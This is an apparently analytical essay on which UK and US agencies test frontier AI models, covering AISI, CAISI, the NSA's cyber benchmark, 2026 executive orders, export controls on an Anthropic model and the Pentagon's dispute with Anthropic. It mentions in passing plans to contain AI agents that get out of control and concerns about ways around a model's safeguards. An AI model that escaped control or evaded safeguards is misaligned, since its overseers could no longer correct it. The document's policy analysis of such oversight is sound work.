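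The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a report from the New York Times, describes about 100 AISI employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They publish research and work with the security agencies to prepare for new threats. British intelligence agencies, for instance, reportedly got access to Mythos through AISI.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, along with AI strategy and the job of getting civil servants to use AI. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister's national security staff, who have long been based there, but at least as much to the officials who promote AI. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), gives growth and public services as the reasons for the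 AI changes and does not mention security.

MI5, the domestic security service, claimed the task of assessing AI threats that October. Its head, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre that would "separate the bluster from the realities", according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). The centre will use expertise from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, citing Politico. MI5 already hosts similar centres on terrorism and hostile states. McCallum wanted to prevent agencies from producing conflicting assessments, and he left it to the government to decide how to respond.

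AISI still tests the models, but someone at MI5 may now decide how much a worrying result matters compared with a report of a terrorist trying out drones. A single assessment is easier for ministers to use, but it can hide a disagreement they ought to know about, for example if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and MI5 has seen nobody misuse it.

The same month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI and the NCSC would work with the culture and digital department on ways to contain AI agents that get out of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

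### The American division of tests

CAISI started inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI, and the Commerce Department announced the institute within days. The order also required developers of the largest models to report their own safety tests to Commerce. Although this requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, a civilian department administered it. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their models before and after release.

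Biden settled the security agencies' part a year after his order, in a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. It was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) divides the tests by subject and by secrecy:

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
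|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CAISI | The NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI | The Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI to plan them; Energy to set up a pilot project |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | The Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | The same |
| Models acting autonomously | CAISI | None assigned |

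The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, was the natural choice to test AI models on nuclear weapons. US law restricts information about their design so tightly that CAISI's staff could not have written good test questions.

Under the memorandum, CAISI was the main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. If CAISI or any other agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would tell the developer. Agencies had to send CAISI the results of their own safety tests within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. In a fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House described CAISI as staffed by technical experts who understood a fast-changing technology.

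CAISI had no authority over the government's own use of AI. An intelligence agency that wanted to use a model for national security would do its own evaluation, and any agency could test a model it was thinking of buying, even before public release. The NSA could therefore examine a new model as a customer without going through CAISI's programme.

Cyber is the hardest case because CAISI and the NSA both had to test for the same danger. Suppose CAISI's test shows that a model cannot break into a well-defended network, but the NSA's classified test shows that it can. The memorandum's section on testing has no rule for deciding between the two results. The NSA should report its result to CAISI but may have to withhold its method. CAISI would then have to warn a company about a weakness that CAISI could not describe and perhaps did not fully understand. NIST was in much the same position when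 it relied on the NSA's knowledge of elliptic curves.

A committee could at least bring such disagreements into the open. In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests together and try them on models in joint exercises. Most members of the committee that wrote computer security policy under Reagan's directive came from defence and intelligence. By contrast, CAISI, a civilian body, chaired TRAINS, though it had no power to give the other members orders.

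The memorandum is better evidence of what Biden's officials intended than of what the agencies did. Its shortest deadline for a testing programme gave the NSA and the Energy Department 120 days, until February 2025, a month after Donald Trump took office. On his first day, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order and told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums. Some of the civilian testing was already under way. CAISI and AISI had jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and they published joint results on OpenAI's o1 in December.

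### From safety to standards

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kyle had renamed the British institute to stress threats to the nation, but Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

Even so, CAISI's new tasks were similar to its old ones. It would remain industry's main contact in government and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, which Lutnick called "demonstrable risks". It would work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also got some tasks aimed more at foreign competition, such as assessing foreign AI systems for back doors and resisting foreign regulation of American products.

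Under Biden's memorandum, the unclassified tests were also supposed to cover risks to civil rights where appropriate, including discrimination and threats to free expression. Lutnick's announcement did not include these risks. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, went further and told NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Critics of the British renaming can fairly make the same point here, since both governments kept the risks that interest security agencies and removed most of the social ones, though the American government presented this as a defence of free speech.

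The action plan left CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies expert in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Homeland Security would lead a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, with CAISI as a partner. Britain kept its research on controlling AI inside AISI, so the American arrangement gave the military more influence over this research.

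### Two settlements

In Abbott's terms, Britain gave its security agencies advisory jurisdiction. AISI runs the tests and owns the results, while GCHQ, the NCSC and Dstl have a recognised right to contribute what they know. Since MI5 set up its assessment centre, AISI has also been an adviser, supplying evidence for a judgement that the centre will write.

But the published documents do not show who writes AISI's most sensitive test questions. If the NCSC designs the cyber tests and AISI's engineers only run them, the NCSC's role is closer to intellectual jurisdiction. The roles of adviser and tester must also have become less distinct when GCHQ's chief AI officer became AISI's director, as Abbott would expect.

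In 2024, the American government divided AI testing among several agencies. CAISI and the NSA were each responsible for part of the cyber tests, and neither could overrule the other, while the Energy Department had full jurisdiction over nuclear risks. In 2025, Trump's officials kept CAISI as the lead on unclassified testing, but they did not publish anything as detailed about who would run the classified tests.

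The division depended on how much of the important testing could stay unclassified. If the best cyber tests came to rely on secret software flaws, the NSA's share would grow without anyone changing the rules. The British arrangement is less exposed to this because secret and public tests can take place inside the same institute. But it also means outsiders know less about how much influence the security agencies have.

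### Why did civilian departments get the job?

The simplest explanation is that DSIT and NIST already had responsibility for AI. DSIT was in charge of AI policy when Sunak wanted a taskforce. Congress had made NIST's predecessor responsible for computer security standards in 1987, and NIST had published its guide to AI risks in January 2023. A president or prime minister in a hurry tends to give a new task to whoever already does the most similar work. Three other explanations may also be part of the answer.

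Company trust is the explanation best supported by official documents. Both governments relied on developers to submit their models voluntarily. DSIT wrote that AISI's work would depend on access to companies' systems, and hoped AISI could be a "trusted intermediary" where competition law and trade secrets kept developers from talking to one another. A developer with customers abroad might also prefer a civilian tester to an agency known for hacking.

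Later events suggest that this preference was not very strong. Anthropic disclosed in November 2024 that the National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing one of its models in a top-secret environment since April, six months before Biden's memorandum. In April 2026, AISI, then directed by Beaumont, was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos from Anthropic for safety testing. Companies may care about an institute's formal independence and technical skill, but close ties to intelligence agencies evidently do not deter all of them.

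Hogarth was concerned with recruitment and speed. When he arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one researcher working on frontier AI, who had interrupted his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce had a team with more than 50 years of combined experience, some of it from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An intelligence agency would have found this harder, because its vetting takes months. GCHQ also hires only British citizens, while the leader of AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American.

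This explains why Britain wanted a new unit with unusual freedom. It does less to explain why the unit went to DSIT, which had almost no experts of its own, while GCHQ had an AI research lab. Hogarth gave much of the credit to Sunak's support and to Ilott, who came from the prime minister's office. In 2026 Hogarth still thought good people were easy to lose, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports his warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The explanation is weaker still for the United States. In his memorandum, Biden told the defence and intelligence agencies to change their hiring because they were short of AI experts, but NIST had to compete for the same people on government pay.

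There is very little evidence for the third explanation, that officials wanted to keep testing out of the hands of intelligence agencies. The taskforce presented the GCHQ director's place on its board as an advantage, and in its first year as AISI it published a review thanking her and Collins for their support. Biden's memorandum gave the NSA a large role. It also told agencies to make sure that nobody could mistake classified chemical and biological tests for weapons development. That would be a reason to keep a civilian body involved, but it concerns foreign suspicion more than rivalry at home.

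Officials may still have argued in private about whether intelligence agencies should control the institutes. The 1987 dispute over the NSA's role in computer security left a public record because Congress held hearings while writing a law. Sunak and Biden created their institutes without legislation, so nobody had to defend the choice of department in public. British cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years, so those on the taskforce should open in 2043.

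## Who gained control of frontier model testing in the United States in 2026?

No single agency gained control of frontier model testing in 2026. By December, the NSA's director had the formal power to decide which models count as especially capable hacking tools. CAISI still had the job of testing models, but it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results. A few senior officials in and around the White House made the decisions that did the most to hold back models.

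Trump's executive orders document the formal changes, but much of the rest of this account relies on anonymous officials, some of whom were describing colleagues they disagreed with.

### April and May

Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April drew in the Treasury, which had little history in AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June guide for people considering work in the field. Also in April, he and Vice President JD Vance questioned the chief executives of large technology companies about the security of their models. The Treasury helps protect the financial system, so Bessent had good reason to worry about a model that could find flaws in banking software.

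CAISI's new director was dismissed the same month, within days of his arrival. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* states the dismissal as fact but gives no reason for it, so the dismissal is poor evidence of a contest between agencies. A senior Commerce official later claimed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also invited two White House officials that April to help manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The official spoke anonymously to the news site The Information, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the claim in October.

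In early May the administration's plans changed almost daily. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 4 May that the White House was considering a working group to oversee pre-deployment testing. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites a Politico report of 5 May that officials were considering government vetting of new models. It says that the administration was backing away from tighter regulation by 7 May, and that a lobbyist told Politico the next day that factions in the White House disagreed about what to do.

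On 8 May, CAISI removed from its website a recent announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Unnamed sources told the *Washington Post* that the reason was "sensitivity" at the White House. Removing the announcement did not cancel the agreements, and in June Horizon still described CAISI as having agreements with the frontier developers.

Cairncross's office proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the *Post* (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that the administration was sharply split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role. One of their sources called the argument a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. This differs slightly from the contest in their headline, because a White House aide does not necessarily speak for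 a spy agency. Cairncross works for the President and runs an office of a few dozen people. If the Commerce official was right about April, Cairncross proposed the rival centre within weeks of being offered a role in running the existing one.

The White House then cancelled the planned signing of an executive order on AI security. Horizon, relying on press reports, writes that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, intervened to delay an earlier version. The delay apparently changed little about each agency's role, since Lawfare found the order Trump eventually signed nearly identical to a leaked draft Politico published on 22 May. The clearest known change is the reported cut in early access from up to 90 days to 30, but the draft with the 90-day limit may be older than the leaked one.

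### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The Federal Register text gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. They had to consult Cairncross, Kratsios and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department. The order does not name CAISI. It lists the Treasury first and names no leader, but *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the group as led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark.

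The next step is to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Suppose the benchmark had 100 break-in tasks and the threshold were 40. A model that completed 41 would be covered, but raising the threshold to 60 would exempt it even if the tasks stayed the same.

The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean setting the threshold or judging each model against it. Ropes & Gray interprets the order as giving him the final say on designation. Under either reading, he has great influence over the official threshold for danger. He must consult the national cyber director, Kratsios, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other people from the Defense Department. The order doesn't require him to consult Commerce, which has a right to comment on the benchmark, or the Treasury.

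The third step is a voluntary framework for developers, also due by 1 August. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. For example, if a company planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. The framework must protect the company's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.

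Breaking Defense pointed out that a company may never learn the result of the NSA's assessment, because the agencies have to share it only "as appropriate". The order does not explain how the NSA would test a model that its developer withheld. Presumably the agency would wait for the release and then test the model as a customer, so withholding it could only delay the label.

The ban on mandatory licensing is limited to the section that contains it: nothing "in this section" authorises a licence, permit or preclearance requirement for new models. A later clause preserves any authority that a department already has by law. A department with an older legal power over AI models therefore kept it, which mattered ten days later.

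The Congressional Research Service noted practical gaps in the order, which does not define a covered frontier model and relies on money that agencies already have. The Treasury, for instance, had not specifically asked for funds for the software-flaw clearinghouse it has to run. It is also unclear who will do the technical work on the benchmark.

The order clearly reduced CAISI's role in cyber testing. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, CAISI led the unclassified cyber tests and was the main contact for companies, while the 2026 order gives its parent body only a right to comment. But the order covers only cyber capabilities and did not change CAISI's agreements with companies or its work on chemical and biological risks.

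### The June memorandum

Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the Defense Department already had agreements, announced in May, with eight companies to run their systems on the department's classified networks.

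The memorandum also gives the NSA more reasons to work with developers. It directs the agency's AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their technology. Horizon expects this could include joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff and advice on securing data centres. The memorandum also directs the Energy Department to support an AI "test range" for national security uses and the Director of National Intelligence to lead on gathering intelligence about foreign AI, but it does not mention the Commerce Department.

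A company that depends on the NSA to vet its staff and secure its buildings might find it awkward to refuse a request to see an unreleased model, even though this help gives the agency no right to inspect one.

### CAISI stops publishing

According to AP, Congress started asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. Press reports said CAISI had been told to stop.

Who gave the instruction remains unclear, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Security officials may have wanted to keep dangerous findings secret, but that alone would not explain a complete halt, because CAISI's public work included comparisons of Chinese and American models that would have been of little use to hackers. Critics who spoke to AP worried that the administration might mute findings to please the technology industry. The centre may also have finished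 fewer reports because it was small, had lost staff and had no permanent leader. Some results still reached the public through a partner, as when Scale AI released the chemistry test it had developed with CAISI in October.

The industry explanation does not fit at least one large developer, which wanted a stronger CAISI. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and Horizon reports that OpenAI and others also wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations that the June order had assigned to the NSA.

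### The export controls on Anthropic

Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A bureau of the Commerce Department administers the American rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The bureau's work on AI had mostly involved chips and chipmaking machines, but in June 2026 the administration applied the rules to an AI model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article based mostly on anonymous accounts from two administration officials and a senior White House official, describes what happened next. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House about ways to get past the model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request for feedback, according to a person familiar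 with its discussions. By the next morning Bessent, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were meeting about the model. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily, including in several tense calls to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The administration then imposed the controls, and Anthropic withdrew Fable.

Restricting foreign access would not normally end sales to Americans, but Anthropic withdrew the model altogether, perhaps because a company that offers a model to anyone with an internet connection can't easily keep every foreigner out.

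*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, dates the controls to 12 June and adds that they also covered Mythos 5, a related model. It qualifies the decision to impose them with "reportedly", but not the reversal on 30 June. By 26 June the government had begun choosing customers, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). A new OpenAI model also had a limited release that day. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the June order, developers were supposed to choose early users together with the government, through a voluntary framework that was not due until August.

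This is the best evidence about who could stop a release. The NSA's label cannot have been the basis for the decision, since the benchmark behind it was not due for another seven weeks. Commerce had apparently lost the argument over testing, but it held the legal power. However, the Treasury secretary, the cyber director and the chief of staff were the ones who discussed what to do with that power. CAISI's voluntary agreements had no comparable force.

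Hostility to Anthropic could explain some of this. In February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The later restrictions on OpenAI's models suggest that hostility isn't the whole explanation, but it could still have influenced the decision of 12 June.

In August, two months after the order was issued, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba asked for access to all the models. Even if he mostly wanted to use them, an agency with assured access would have had little reason to ask.

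### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside reviews. The same day he signed Executive Order 14434, on official terminology, which renamed CAISI again without changing its powers.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four is from Commerce, the Treasury or Homeland Security. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported that the group answers to Trump and Wiles. El Cronista's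 *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted the day after the announcement that Trump had not specified the group's authority or given it a role in enforcing the accord.

Clayton's appointment is weak evidence of a victory for the intelligence agencies, because he had been Director of National Intelligence for only two months. Before that he had been a federal prosecutor and, in Trump's first term, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* he compared the work ahead with the way financial regulators and banks had developed risk models together. The force coordinates policy and does not test models, so it is not the centre that Cairncross's office had proposed in May.

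*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter establishes it for 120 days, until mid-February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the task force divided its work. Michael leads on reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson on law enforcement. Clayton and Cairncross run a group on carrying out the accord, and Sacks leads a study of AI risks.

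Michael's job matters most for the contest over access because he, a Pentagon official, is to develop the system through which AI companies warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards) and other problems. CAISI may still be the companies' official contact for testing.

The force itself has no obvious way to punish a company. Its leaders warned in a joint statement that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But according to a White House account, the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, and Clayton told CNBC that any enforcement would come through the FTC or the Justice Department.

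CAISI's position changed around the same time, though accounts differ on how. On 12 October The Information, citing a White House official, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. The Commerce official who described Lutnick's invitation in April had portrayed the department as more willing to share control. Both officials had a reason to present events as they did. In November two former government officials told AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In these accounts the White House wanted more direct control, but CAISI was still formally part of Commerce, with the head of NIST as its acting director. AP also described some people who thought being closer to Trump might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

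On 3 December members of the force met representatives of the six companies. According to a White House statement summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by the end of the month it would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. These commitments leave much of the checking to the companies and to auditors they pay. CNA reports no role in them for CAISI or the NSA.

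### Authority, influence and technical work

By December, the body with the most formal authority over a model was often not the one doing the technical work.

| Body | Formal authority | Practical influence | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Its director has the final say on which models are "covered" | Strong on cyber, though it still wanted more access in August | Helps build the classified benchmark; reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations |
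| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers; its parent body can comment on the benchmark | Weakened by the loss of two directors and the halt to publication | More than 40 evaluations by May |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark; runs the clearinghouse for software flaws | Large, mainly through Bessent | Little that outsiders can see |
| CISA | Helps build the benchmark; gives orders to civilian agencies on cyber defence | Limited by the loss of about a third of its staff in a year | Defends civilian networks |
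| Commerce's export control bureau | Can restrict foreign access to a model | Its powers were decisive in June, but senior officials elsewhere drove the decision | No known role in testing |
| White House staff | Agencies must consult them on the benchmark and the label | Greatest of all in June and July, if the anonymous accounts are right | No known role in testing |
| Super Intelligence Force | A 120-day charter, with no known power to test models or punish companies | Leads talks with companies on the accord | A risk study |

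The column on formal authority is the most reliable because it comes mostly from published texts. The entries on influence could change if officials release minutes or drafts. The technical column is incomplete because the most sensitive tests are secret. The order does not require anyone to announce that a model has received the label, so there might be little public evidence of the benchmark even if it works.

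In Abbott's terms, the NSA's director gained full jurisdiction over one narrow judgement, whether a model is especially capable at hacking. CAISI's side only advises on that judgement but keeps the rest of its work. The 1989 agreement between the NSA and NIST also gave the civilian body less authority than its official position suggested, but it set out a procedure for settling disagreements. The 2026 order has none, and disputes seem to have gone to Wiles and her colleagues.

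### Agency interests or presidential politics?

Allison and Halperin's account of bargaining fits the June order well. Three agencies build the benchmark, the director of one of them makes the final determination, and other agencies have a right to comment. This arrangement looks more like a compromise than a planned design. The reported positions also mostly match people's jobs. Bessent worried about banks, and Commerce officials wanted to keep testing in Commerce. Lutnick's reported invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross is harder to explain, unless he hoped that sharing CAISI would keep it from losing the work entirely.

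Wilson's theory that agencies avoid tasks that bring public arguments explains one feature of the NSA's role. A secret benchmark lets the NSA influence how a model is treated without defending its judgement in public, so the label may have been less unwelcome than an open safety verdict. Niskanen's theory gets little support, since the order brought no new money, but it isn't refuted either, because the President assigned the work and the agencies may not have asked for it. Abbott's theory predicts that the NSA would gain cyber testing. It explains less well why the Treasury, which had almost no record in AI policy, became joint developer of the benchmark. According to the theory, the Treasury should struggle to keep that role unless it acquires the expertise.

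Bigo's prediction is hard to test on this evidence. He would expect the NSA or the intelligence director's office to have pressed for control, and they may have. But the official known to have proposed the new centre worked at the White House. Horizon reports that Cairncross's office also led much of the drafting of the June order, which requires agencies to consult him at nearly every step. The centre was never set up. Zegart would suspect that existing agencies had blocked a competitor, but nobody has said publicly who opposed the centre.

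The alternative is Krasner's view that a president chooses the bargainers and decides whom to listen to. This view fits much of what happened. Wiles reportedly pushed for a voluntary framework, Sacks reportedly delayed the order, and a small group around them handled the Fable decision. In October, Trump picked four officials from different parts of the government to lead on AI. Their agencies' claims to the task can hardly explain why he gave critical infrastructure to a personnel director. The timing also followed public alarm more than any change in the agencies. According to AP, Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI.

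Trump's dislike of regulation can explain why the order was voluntary, but not why the NSA's director got the final say instead of NIST's. The NSA's knowledge of hacking explains that more simply than anyone's ambition does. Overall, White House politics seems to have mattered more than agency interests for how strict the controls were and when they came, while the agencies' existing skills probably had more effect on which agency got which task.

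That judgement could be wrong, because some kinds of influence leave better evidence than others. White House and Commerce officials talked to reporters all year, but an NSA official who lobbied for the label in a classified meeting would have left much less of a trace. In the 1980s, a memo by one of the NSA's own officials revealed the agency's part in Reagan's directive.

Both explanations may also overstate how much people's decisions mattered. Horizon says the current agencies lead because the models' sudden progress was in hacking. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expects a similar shock in biology soon, though many others are sceptical. If he is right, the NSA's label would be of little use, since its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The Energy Department's laboratories, which have no task under the June order, would have a strong claim to the testing,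 and so would CAISI if it still had the staff. If the NSA took over the biological tests anyway, it would be much harder to argue that expertise had determined which agency does the testing.

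## What authority do military and police bodies claim over AI?

Apart from the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, American military and police bodies have played little part in testing frontier models. Armed forces usually deal with AI developers as customers, and prosecutors usually deal with them when investigating crimes. Some AI laws exempt military and intelligence agencies altogether.

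### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms allowed the Defense Department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer networks. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these limits, which existed only in the contract.

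In autumn 2025 the US defense department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. For example, a model could combine records of people's movements, purchases and web browsing into a profile of almost everyone, even if an agency had obtained each record lawfully.

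Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. So the two sides disagreed less about any planned use than about who would decide which uses were allowed. Emil Michael, the department's head of technology, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officers to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be a serious problem during a missile attack. Anthropic could answer that the department was free to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

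In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

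### What the designation does

A supply-chain risk designation excludes a supplier from certain government work because its products might compromise the systems that contain them. Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts later decided the cases on the difference in the laws' wording.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
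| The risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Decision | A California judge set the designation aside in August 2026 | An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September 2026 |

Under the second law, the department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for it. An aircraft maker, for instance, could not use Claude to write software for a fighter jet but could still use it for an airliner. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the boundary is less clear for a payroll system that serves both projects. Some contractors may drop Claude entirely to be safe.

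Hegseth's original announcement went much further, barring every military contractor from any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made Amazon, an Anthropic investor, choose between the company and the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed such a ban.

### Why two courts disagreed

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The day after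 Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here".

Part of the case concerned which Pentagon office had jurisdiction. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said that reorganisations in 2025 and his office's expertise had made it responsible for supply-chain risks from AI. In Abbott's terms, his office had taken over the task in the workplace before anyone changed the rules. Lin ruled that this broke the department's regulations. Whatever the merits of Michael's assessment, an official seeking a concession from a company is badly placed to judge how dangerous that company is.

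The D.C. Circuit appeals court considered only the designation under section 4713 and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. The majority also saw the government's action as a response to a contract dispute, whereas Lin had seen it as retaliation for speech.

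The rulings rest on different facts about the technology as well as different laws. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model after delivering it, while Katsas was concerned about what the company might train into the next one. Both can be right, but Katsas's concern applies to every AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

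The case continues. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, contrasting military needs with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

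Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast, since the court rarely grants requests for full-court review. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while civilian agencies may use Claude.

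### Is a demanding customer an overseer?

Gold, in *'It feels like early COVID'*, describes the Pentagon as taking its own path on AI regulation. Its purchasing resembles regulation in some ways. Hegseth's clause applies to every company that sells AI services to the department, and a designation affects thousands of contractors outside the dispute. The department can also punish a company severely. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

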